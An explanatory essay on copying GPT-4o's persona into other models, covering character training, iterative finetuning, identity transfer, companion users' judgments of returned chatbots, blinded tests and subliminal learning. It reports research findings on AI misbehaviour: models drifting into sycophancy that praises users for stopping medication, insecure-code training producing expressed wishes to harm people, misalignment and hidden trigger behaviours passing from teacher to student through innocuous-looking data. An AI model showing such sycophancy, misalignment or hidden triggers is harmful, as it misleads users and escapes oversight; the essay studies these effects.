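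GPT-4o transcripts offer less of this than the recorded sessions did, because they contain finished replies, usually without the reasoning or the record of actions that made later distillation effective. But someone rebuilding GPT-4o today may not need to copy much ability, since a newer student such as Gemma 4 31B may be better than the 2024 model at mathematics or programming before any fine-tuning. Training could then make the student worse, as when Lambent's model stopped writing out its reasoning. If the student keeps its abilities, it will correctly answer some questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which helps the user but makes the copy less exact.

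A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a student closely resembles its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a student can perform well while its predictions still differ substantially from the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should state in advance which of the teacher's behaviours a student needs to keep, and test for those.

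### Training a character on purpose

Imitating a log gives a model a personality indirectly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing it deliberately. The sarcastic, caring and poetic models that all refused to help with steroids came from this project. The project covers 11 characters, including a sycophantic one and a malevolent one, in three small instruct models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

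The work starts with about ten first-person statements that describe the character. One statement for the humorous character is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next stage is preference training. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the description in its system prompt and answers a large set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the description. DPO then uses about 6 million tokens of data to train the student to prefer the in-character answers to its own. Maiya and colleagues leave the description out of the training examples so that the student learns the character as its normal way of answering. They also add a small SFT term for the chosen answers, because DPO tends to make even those less likely.

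In the last stage, the student produces its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens.

The researchers tested how firmly the characters held by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts. A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. On average, the fully trained models stayed in character most reliably.

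A second test began each conversation with an answer from the original, untrained model, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". The earlier answer tends to make the trained model return to the ordinary assistant's voice. Maiya and colleagues report the classifier's F1 score (maximum 1), which combines how many of a character's answers it finds with how often its labels are right. After preference training alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After training on the self-generated transcripts as well, they rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

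The training also made the three models more alike. Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, then had another model infer which it had picked. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. Training on a strong character can evidently override many of the differences between students.

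Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training barely changes general ability, except with the malevolent character, whose description encourages misleading answers. Most of their results support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. Qwen improved on another benchmark at the same time, so averaging the scores would have hidden the drop.

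Lambert (2025), who advised this project, writes in a post about it, *Opening the black box of character training*, that it is easy to train a character into a model but hard to produce data that matches the intended character, because a dataset can easily teach something slightly different. He also found Qwen's existing personality harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's, which is relevant to anyone using MirrorFlow's default student.

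These tests show that a small model can hold a character firmly, but not that it can closely match an existing one such as GPT-4o's. The classifier only has to distinguish a sarcastic assistant from a poetic or apologetic one, and the differences between GPT-4o and a near-copy would be much finer. There was also no original to compare the characters with, only a page of description.

The self-generated stage suits a builder with old logs because it needs no teacher, but the student makes up details of the character. When Maiya and colleagues asked their relaxed, nonchalant Llama for a biography, it wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". A copy of Luca trained this way might become much more consistent but less like the original.

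### The same characters writing emails

All of these tests took place in chat, the format the models had been trained on. In 2026 other researchers tested ten of the same characters on office tasks. They gave each model a long system prompt, a set of tools and a task, and simulated the tools' responses until the model sent an email. Then they ran the body of the email through the classifier that Maiya and colleagues had used.

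In ordinary chat, the researchers reproduced the original results, with F1 scores from 0.86 to 0.94. On the emails, the same trained models scored between 0.29 and 0.55. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so part of each character carried over. Models with only the preference training scored between 0.18 and 0.26, so the self-generated transcripts helped here too. The drop varied a lot between characters.

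It isn't clear that the tools caused the drop. A model usually writes an email on someone else's behalf, and even a sarcastic assistant might leave the sarcasm out of a message to a client. A fairer comparison would include emails written in an ordinary chat. The classifier was also trained on chat answers, so it may miss a character in an email that a human reader would recognise.

The same problem would come up in testing a copy of GPT-4o. If the copy writes dull emails, the imitation may have failed, or GPT-4o's emails may have been dull too. Telling which would require emails from GPT-4o itself, either from a log or from the API while it is still available.

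### Copies of copies

Once someone publishes a copy of GPT-4o, others can train on the copy's output, and builders may retrain their own copies on newer conversations. If each round of training exaggerated the persona a little, a flattering model could become extremely flattering after a few rounds.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing manner they call "bliss". ("Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing.) For each trait, they first trained a model on a small set of examples. In each later round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous round's model's replies to people asking for everyday advice. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

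With SFT, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. Larger samples preserved them better, and with enough data the bliss trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew in a few runs, but tiny changes could remove this growth. For example, the optimistic trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth round when that model had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues tried 170 times to reproduce such growth from the beginning and succeeded once.

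When a trait did grow stronger, the text usually became incoherent, and one optimistic model wrote little but good-luck emoji. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because the few models that grew more sycophantic still wrote fluently and praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

Optimism and bliss grew reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO to keep training the same model, often with little loss of coherence. In each round, they marked the latest model's replies as chosen and the original model's replies as rejected. When they restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. Repeated DPO rewards the model for moving further from the original, so the changes add up, whereas SFT trains a student to match its predecessor, and the match is usually a little worse each time.

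A chain of home-made copies, each trained by SFT on the previous copy's replies, is therefore more likely to lose GPT-4o's character gradually than to exaggerate it. A builder who keeps updating the same model with DPO, marking its warmest replies as chosen, is at greater risk of exaggerating it. A single round of Chen and colleagues' method wouldn't create this cycle.

This evidence is a limited guide to GPT-4o. Roe and colleagues used single questions rather than long conversations, and each chain used the same student model throughout. In a real chain the students would probably differ, and each would add its own habits. A steady score for one trait also doesn't show that the rest of the persona survived, since a fourth-generation copy could be as gushing as the first but have lost its sense of humour.

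### Which habits transfer, and from how much data

A model can learn a conversational habit from a few thousand replies if the habit appears often in them. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question, which it did about 91% of the time. They then trained small base models on 3,009 of its answers, with the instruction removed. Google's Gemma asked follow-up questions at 88.9% of Llama's rate, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, at 80.9%, and Qwen at 45.2%. The models still learned the habit when only 582 of the answers contained the question. Imitation could also copy habits that GPT-4o got from OpenAI's system prompt.

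An exaggerated trait takes even less data to copy. Roe and colleagues needed only 18 examples to make a model strongly sycophantic by their measure, but the examples were caricatures. In one, the chatbot calls replacing all your books with rocks a "genius move." GPT-4o's ordinary warmth is subtler, so a student model learns less from each reply.

A student model easily picks up fixed phrases and layouts that its teacher uses constantly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the mathematics answers examined, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its stock phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in 33%. But a customised prompt template can suppress these markers during distillation, so a builder can lose them by accident. Students also copy less visible patterns. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues,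 2025) found that students tend to use the same sequences of parts of speech as their teachers, which can help identify the teacher when shared wording doesn't.

Imitation is much less reliable for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models with a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time it appeared. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, although students trained on the teachers' full output probabilities could inherit much more. A hidden trigger is artificial, but GPT-4o's response to a user in crisis, for example, may have been as specific and as rare in any one person's log.

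Even a successful imitation of style can make a model less useful. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) covers a related problem, making a model write abstracts in the style of particular human authors. A classifier matched 49.8% of the texts to the right author after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 31.0% for a model that had seen no examples. But the quality score, a preference rate, fell from 97.9% to 38.1%. Putting the same examples in the prompt kept quality at 91.5% but conveyed none of the style, and the classifier matched only 28.1% of the texts correctly. If the same holds for imitating a chatbot, pasting old conversations into a newer model may produce good replies that don't sound like GPT-4o, while fine-tuning hard on those conversations may bring the voice back but make the replies worse.

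## Does the copy take on the original's identity?

Fine-tuning a student model on a chatbot's replies can change what the student calls itself, even when the replies never mention the chatbot's name. But a student that takes the chatbot's name can keep its own opinions. A user's feeling that a companion has come back is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it seems, because a judge can prefer an exaggerated copy to the original.

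### Learning a name from answers that never mention it

In July 2026 researchers published an experiment on how training on ordinary answers affects a model's stated identity. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other teacher models answer 1,000 everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset with human-written answers. They removed every example that mentioned AI or named a model or company, then used LoRA to train open models on each teacher's answers. They asked each student model 22 questions about its identity, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

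The clearest results came from OLMo-3-32B, a base model. Before fine-tuning, it identified as GPT in 25.6% of its answers. Training on the human-written answers raised this to 45.5%, partly because the model named some AI more often, so the model trained on those answers is the right control. After training on GPT-4o's answers, the rate was 70.5%. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers had a larger effect, with OLMo identifying as Claude in 52.8% of its answers, compared with 2.8% in the control.

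Some newer teachers had much less influence. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed OLMo's stated identity. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, with a rate of 54.0%, though it generally had less effect than Sonnet 4 across all the students.

The researchers ran each training set-up with only one random seed, and the eight answers to each question are not independent. If each of the 22 questions counted only once, a rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. The 25-point rise in GPT claims is therefore less certain than the 50-point rise in Claude claims, although it is supported by the finding that training on GPT-4o's answers made eight of the nine base models significantly more likely to identify as GPT.

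Results varied across ten instruct models. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS only became more likely to call itself GPT, and a model called Inkling responded only to Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen 3.5 model changed most. Developers often train instruct models to give their own name, which may make a new name harder to learn. Gemma 4 31B, the model that Lambent and Luca's author used, changed much less in its instruct version than in its base version.

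A copy of GPT-4o built on an instruct model may therefore still call itself Gemma or Qwen after learning GPT-4o's voice. Unlike the experiment's filtered answers, personal logs can also teach the copy a name directly, for example if GPT-4o often signed its replies "Luca".

### Why a style can bring a name with it

The researchers think the link between style and name comes from pre-training. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, often with the chatbot's name nearby. A base model can learn from this text how Claude writes and that the writer of such text calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning the model on that style then makes it more likely to use the name.

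This is a special case of a theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Marks and colleagues propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that training it on a reply shifts the chatbot towards the sort of character who would give that reply. For example, they argue that training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people because someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. Similarly, a thousand replies in GPT-4o's style are evidence that the character is ChatGPT, which says it works for OpenAI. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory covers.

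Several details of the July experiment fit this explanation. GPT-4o's answers affected every base model except Pythia, whose pre-training text predates ChatGPT. Among the others, the effects were larger in models with more recent pre-training text. OLMo-3, whose pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, rarely took on DeepSeek's identity. A newer teacher may also write too differently from the well-known older models for a student to connect the two. The students mostly named older, more popular models from the teacher's family instead of the exact teacher.

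Frontier models make a similar mistake when asked who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 single stories, news articles and opinion pieces without a list of candidates. It named the right lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But it never identified the exact model when that model was released in 2026, and tended to name an older one from the same lab. If pre-training text is the cause, GPT-4o's identity is unusually easy to pass on, because people have posted and discussed so much ChatGPT text.

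### Does the name follow the style or the author?

To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in a caveman's voice and strip their formatting. One rewritten answer began "Me talk place names by country." The researchers then trained the three instruct models that had responded most strongly to the original answers on the rewritten ones. The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three.

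DeepSeek-V3.1 was the exception. The original answers had raised its claims to be Claude by 66 percentage points, and the caveman versions still raised them by 28. It may have responded to the content of Claude's answers as well as their phrasing. Content does carry information about which model wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers could still identify the source model after another model had paraphrased or translated its answers. When the answers were summarised, accuracy fell by more than 38% but stayed well above chance.

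The caveman test changed the author along with the style, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the caveman text. The Claude identity might have disappeared because the style changed or because Claude was no longer the author. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a follow-up from August 2026, separates these explanations. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, then trained three student models on the imitations.

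Students trained on one model's imitation of another (for example, Gemini imitating Claude) learned some of the imitated style. A classifier's score for the imitated model rose by about 11 percentage points on their new writing. But they were only 0.3 points more likely to claim to be that model, which is indistinguishable from no change. Their rate of claiming to be the model that actually wrote the answers stayed 17.7 points above the human-written control.

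Subtler traces of the real author, such as habits of syntax, may survive the imitation. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), the researchers still found such habits in students when they ignored obvious formatting markers. A simpler explanation is that the imitations only partly succeeded. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still ranked the real author as the most likely source of the student's writing, so the students may have taken the name that matched the stronger style. However, students that moved further towards the imitated style were no more likely to take the matching name.

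The 17.7-point figure also mixes two effects. Training on human-written answers made DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS much less likely to give their own names, while training on AI-written answers had a smaller effect. Some of GPT-OSS's claims to be GPT therefore reflect an identity it already had. The Qwen student, a smaller base model, became 25 points *less* likely to identify as GPT after training on GPT-4o's normal answers, and the researchers can't explain why. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again a partial exception to the main result, because its claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude when Gemini imitated Claude.

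This matters for companions because GPT-4o wrote Luca's replies while playing a character. If a student model takes on the identity of the model that wrote its training text, one trained on those replies might sometimes call itself ChatGPT, even though it learned Luca's voice. Having another model rewrite the logs during cleaning might also introduce that model's name.

### A new name with the old opinions

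The July researchers also checked whether a student that identified as Claude had adopted Claude's positions. They used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an instruct model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It identified as Claude in 4.0% of its answers after training on human-written text and in 40.3% after training on Claude's answers. They then asked 20 questions on subjects politically sensitive in China, five times each.

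The student kept Qwen's positions. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to the question about Taiwan, while the teachers, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, hedged every time. Over the full set of questions, every version of Qwen asserted the Chinese government's position significantly more often than the two teachers, which almost never did.

The Qwen result comes from one student and a short list of questions, and the student identified as Claude less than half the time. Training on everyday answers would also have done little to change its positions on Taiwan. Such positions can transfer in other conditions, as other researchers found when Chinese censorship passed from a teacher to a different student. Still, the Qwen result shows that a model can adopt a name without adopting the rest of the persona.

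A model's stated identity isn't good evidence of where its training data came from, either. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) counts such slips, including a Qwen model calling itself Claude, as signs of distillation. Yet Phi-4, which its developers openly designed for distillation from GPT, did not have the highest score on that paper's identity test. Further training on instructions also made the slips much rarer, so a model distilled from a well-known chatbot can go without ever calling itself by that chatbot's name.

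### Copying a persona from 50 conversations

Another experiment in 2026 tried to copy a whole persona from an online community. The persona presented itself as an "awakened" AI and talked a lot about recursion and becoming. The researchers first produced a version of GPT-4o that held this persona strongly (the "original"), then fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on 50 of the original's conversations. The experiment was part of an argument about what had stopped such personas from spreading, but its measurements are also useful for judging copies.

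One test measured how favourably each model rated the persona when the model had no system prompt. The model read descriptions of seven possible identities, including the persona, and rated each from −2 to +2. The score was the persona's rating minus the average rating of the other six.

Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the original +0.88 and the GPT-4o copy +1.38. The copy scored higher than the original, so the transfer looks successful but not exact. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42, which could easily be noise because each score comes from just four trials.

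A strong result on GPT-4o may not help users much, because the student and the original had the same underlying weights. Rebuilding a companion on Gemma or Qwen is closer to the Llama case. The persona was also extreme and constantly talked about its own identity, so 50 conversations may have contained more evidence about it than 50 with a subtler companion would.

### "Which answer is yours?"

The second measurement was a recognition test. The original, with the persona's description in its system prompt, was the judge. It received two answers to each of 50 questions, one from itself and one from another model, and had to pick its own. A judge that could not tell them apart would be right about half the time.

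| Source of the other answer | How often the judge picked its own answer |
|---|---|
| The original itself, with the description | 52% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, without the description | 100% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, with the description | 22% |
| The original itself, without the description | 96% |
| GPT-4o copy, without the description | 98% |
| GPT-4o copy, with the description | 58% |
| Llama copy, with the description | 52% |

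The researchers concluded that the judge could not reliably distinguish either copy from itself. The result for the GPT-4o copy is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The judge was right on 29 of 50 questions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 71%. By the usual 5% standard, it would have needed 33 correct answers to rule out guessing. A judge that could recognise itself 65% of the time would fall short of 33 in about half of such tests.

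Scores near 50% can also occur when the judge can tell the two models' answers apart. With ordinary GPT-4o and the description, the judge correctly identified its own answers only 22% of the time, far too low for guessing. It was distinguishing the answers but picking the other model's as its own. If a judge reliably picks its own answers on some questions and a more theatrical model's on others, the score can average out to about 50%.

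The Llama result depended heavily on how the question was worded. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers asked which answer felt as if it came from an entity sharing the judge's identity, and the judge chose the Llama copy over the original 74% of the time. The researchers concluded that the judge favored exaggerated versions of itself, so they rewrote the instructions to warn against caricature and stress accurate identification. The judge then chose the copy 48% of the time. Although this later score is close to chance, the 74% result means that the judge could detect a difference between the copy and the original.

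The description in the prompt accounted for much of what the judge recognised. The judge could easily tell the original without the description from the original with it. Training still made some difference, because the judge treated the trained GPT-4o copy differently from ordinary GPT-4o with the same description. Separating the effects of training and the description for Llama would require comparing the trained copy with untrained Llama given the same description.

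A chatbot may be a poor judge of its own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at identifying which of them had written a text. On the shorter texts, 94% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always claimed to be the author. Desai and colleagues found that newer models are much better at recognising a lab's style, so a current model would probably be a better judge than the GPT-4o persona was.

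### When a user says the companion has returned

A person deciding whether a companion is back usually asks something close to the researchers' first question, which was whether this feels like Luca. If people share the model judge's preference, a copy that exaggerates the pet names, the warmth or the in-jokes could feel more like Luca than GPT-4o's own replies. The experiment tested a model, so it doesn't show that people have this bias, but it does suggest another possible source of error in reports such as "He came back 100%".

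Many users believe that a companion can be separated from the model that runs it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who try to move a companion's "essence" to another platform using chat logs, character descriptions and saved memories. Some of them see the model as a medium through which the companion speaks, and generic replies as out of character.

When a user believes that a companion persists across models, her recognition of it can be almost impossible to disprove. *But He Doesn't Sound the Same*, by Violet/Vox and Jane/Nova, describes two women's efforts to move their companions from ChatGPT to other models. Violet recognises her companion, Vox, in both Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GLM 4.7, though the two sound different. When a reply from Claude seems wrong, she tells it, "That's not you. That's the care model." If familiar replies count as Vox and unfamiliar ones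 count as interference, no reply could show that Vox is absent. This is a reasonable way to describe a relationship, but it can't measure how closely one model matches another.

Other users reach negative or mixed verdicts. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companion users in China, people who had moved a companion to a new platform reported recognition, loss, mixed familiarity or uncertainty. They judged by several things at once, including whether the companion could bring up shared experiences and whether its manner was the same. One user found its manner had changed after the move. Another felt that the companion had survived because it could still refer to details of their earlier conversations, though any model with the right memory file might be able to do that.

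A copy can also seem familiar because of the user's own writing. Blevins (2026) studied the WildChat conversations in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* and found that chatbots adopt their users' style much more than people adopt a chatbot's or each other's. If Luca's author writes to Gemma the way they wrote to GPT-4o, both models will drift towards that style, and some of their resemblance would exist without any fine-tuning.

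Old conversations in the prompt have a similar effect. Tian found that a model continuing another model's conversation takes on the first model's style, and that the effect was still measurable six turns later. When Claude Sonnet wrote the first four turns and DeepSeek took over, a classifier recognized DeepSeek 72% of the time, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. A user who puts old GPT-4o chats in a fine-tuned copy's prompt may therefore credit the training for a resemblance that comes partly from the prompt.

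### What a blinded test would need

A blinded comparison between the copy and the API's GPT-4o should give both models the same conversation history, persona description and memories. It should not rely on continued conversations alone, because shared history makes any two models harder to tell apart.

Tian's method, LINEUP, works similarly and is meant to catch resellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model. It sends the same conversation to the genuine model several times, then ranks the suspect reply among the genuine ones by a score, such as a classifier's estimate of who wrote it. With four genuine replies for comparison, even a genuine fifth reply will rank last one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence. After four turns, the method caught 81% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest conversations. Applied to a copy of Luca, it could find differences that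 the user doesn't notice.

To test whether users recognise the original chatbot, researchers should ask them which reply it wrote. Asking which reply they prefer is useful for deciding which model to use, but it doesn't test recognition. In 2025, visitors to an anonymous developer's website compared unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and chose the one they preferred, as VentureBeat reported in *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. A visitor could prefer GPT-5's reply and still know at once which one GPT-4o wrote.

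Some trials should include an overdone imitation, which GPT-4o could write on request. If the user regularly mistakes it for the normal GPT-4o, a high score for the copy may reflect the user's taste for exaggeration. In other trials, both replies should come from the same model, to show how often the user perceives a difference when the model hasn't changed. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 22% of the discussions about models involved reports of personality drift within a stable version, though some of that drift may have been real, for instance after a change of system prompt.

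Fifty comparisons are too few. A user who can pick out GPT-4o 65% of the time has about an 80% chance of showing it in 90 comparisons. If the true rate is 58%, the same chance requires about 300. A builder who wants to claim that the copy is indistinguishable should also decide in advance how much difference is acceptable, such as the user identifying GPT-4o no more than 60% of the time. A score of 50% would support that claim with 300 comparisons, where the margin of error is about 6 points either way, but not with 50, where it is about 14.

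A separate check could test the copy's identity apart from its voice. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to simple questions. In a blinded trial with about 95 questions, it identified all ten models, and with the best 20 questions it identified eight. One-word answers leave little room for warmth or favourite phrases, so a copy of Luca that fools its user might still match Gemma's profile better than GPT-4o's.

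## Can traits pass through text that does not show them?

The habits described so far were visible in the training text. For example, a student learned to end its answers with a question because its teacher's answers did. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with that trait. If this happened with GPT-4o's transcripts, a copy could inherit dispositions that nobody could find by reading the logs. Whether it can happen depends largely on how closely the teacher and the student are related.

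### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to make a model love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies in a strict format, such as "(285, 574, 384)", which excluded any words about owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without the system prompt. When they asked this student about its favourite animal, it chose owls much more often than before the fine-tuning.

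The researchers also trained a control student on number lists that the same model wrote without the owl prompt, to check whether the prompt made the difference or any training on numbers would have had the same effect. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with code or written-out mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Students of a broadly misaligned teacher became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with written-out reasoning when the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

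Cloud and colleagues checked whether traces of the trait had slipped through the filters. They used language-model classifiers, showed a model the examples in its prompt, and read many examples themselves, but found no reliable sign of the trait. Changing the student model gave better evidence against hidden traces. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had meant "owl", the Qwen student should have been able to learn that too.

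GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, because each could pass preferences to the other. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights. In the version that Nature published in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the condition for transfer is therefore that the two models have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

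### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start with the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. The main idea is easiest to derive when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Let f(θ, x) be the outputs of a model with weights θ on input x. Both models start with weights θ₀, and training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For a small move, the change in the teacher's outputs is approximately

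f(θ₀ + d, x) − f(θ₀, x) ≈ J(x) d

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

The student now trains to match the teacher on some set of inputs, such as requests for numbers. Since it still has the weights θ₀, its error on each input is the change that trait training made to the teacher's output, J(x) d. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by

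s = η · average over x of J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

The inner product of s and d is positive when the two moves point in broadly the same direction:

s · d = η · average over x of ‖J(x) d‖²

Each term is a squared length, so the average can't be negative. To this approximation, it is zero only if trait training left the teacher's outputs unchanged on every input the student sees. These inputs don't have to concern the trait. If the teacher took a single gradient step that made it better at expressing the trait, a positive inner product means the student's small step makes the student better at expressing it too.

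This can happen even in a model with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1 in the teacher and the student, and the trait is a high output on the input (0, 1). Trait training raises the teacher's w₂ to 1.2. The student then trains to match the teacher only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher's output is 2.2 and its own is 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one training step raises both of the student's weights by 0.1. Its output on (0, 1), an input it never trained on, rises from 1 to 1.1, halfway to the teacher's 1.2.

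The guarantee disappears if the student starts with different weights, φ₀. Its error is now f(θ₀ + d, x) − f(φ₀, x), which includes every disagreement between the two original models as well as the effect of the trait. The student also has its own Jacobian, K(x), so the inner product becomes

s · d = η · average over x of [K(x) d] · [f(θ₀ + d, x) − f(φ₀, x)]

The two bracketed vectors can point in different directions, so their inner product can be negative. Suppose the student in the example starts with weights of 2 and 1. Its output on (1, 1) is 3, above the teacher's 2.2, so both weights fall by 0.4. Its output on the trait input then falls from 1 to 0.6, away from the teacher's 1.2. The inner product isn't defined for two models of different sizes.

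Transfer is still possible without the guarantee. If the same student had trained on the teacher's original output of 2 as a control, its output on the trait input would have fallen further, to 0.5, so the trait made a difference of 0.1. The trait transfers here because each weight has the same function in both models. In two networks trained separately, corresponding weights usually have different functions, and only experiments can show how much transfers.

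The argument also covers only one small training step and does not establish how large the effect is, whereas real students are trained for many steps on sampled text. However, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a large effect in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's scores for which digit an image showed.

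### Strong in one model, absent in another

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used Cloud and colleagues' code to test the effect in three open models. They trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers and compared it with a control student whose lists came from an unprompted teacher. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5 7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

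In the case with the largest effect, Qwen students mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of their answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them. Training on chess moves instead of numbers generally produced weaker transfer.

Using single digits strengthened the effect, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to weaken it by leaving less room for a hidden signal. The signal was hard to find in individual lists. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling the panda teacher's lists from control lists, where guessing would score 0.5.

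Some students that picked up a preference also became less reliable. After training on numbers from animal-loving teachers, Qwen gave a straightforward answer to questions about its favourite animal only about half the time, down from 99%. Its other replies included stray mentions of the trait and answers that didn't fit the question.

Testing only the teacher's own trait can miss part of what passes. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on each teacher's data changed a student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. For teacher trait z and answer z′, an entry in their transfer matrix is

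SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

For example, if training raises the probability of "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.3%, its entry is log 3, or about 1.10. If "green" rises from 5% to 20%, its entry is log 4, or about 1.39. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise green more than emerald. Across five models and several kinds of data, answers in the same group as the teacher's trait, such as similar colours or cities in the same region, gained more on average than answers in other groups.

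Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of 900 cases, or 75.3%. The teacher's trait came first in the remaining quarter. Each trait had 29 competitors, so a random ranking would put it first only about 3% of the time, and the observed rate was about seven times that. All of the teachers and students shared a starting model, so the matrix doesn't show which traits would pass between model families.

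### What the student learns from the numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student mostly learns a single steering vector, a fixed list of values that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to its internal activity. Prompting the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher favour cats and, for reasons specific to that model, slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the change in the numbers. The student can most easily reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it favour cats too.

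Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, its data lost nearly all of its effect on a student. When they undid the change along the student's own vector after training, the student lost more than half of the trait. They could also predict which of 16 animals would transfer. The animals that transferred were usually those whose vectors had a strong effect when added directly, and the four whose vectors had no effect in Qwen didn't transfer.

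In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) focus on how such a faint signal builds up. They compare each list's log probability under the teacher's trait prompt with its log probability under neutral prompts. The difference can be positive or negative for any one list, but its average over the teacher's own lists can't be negative.

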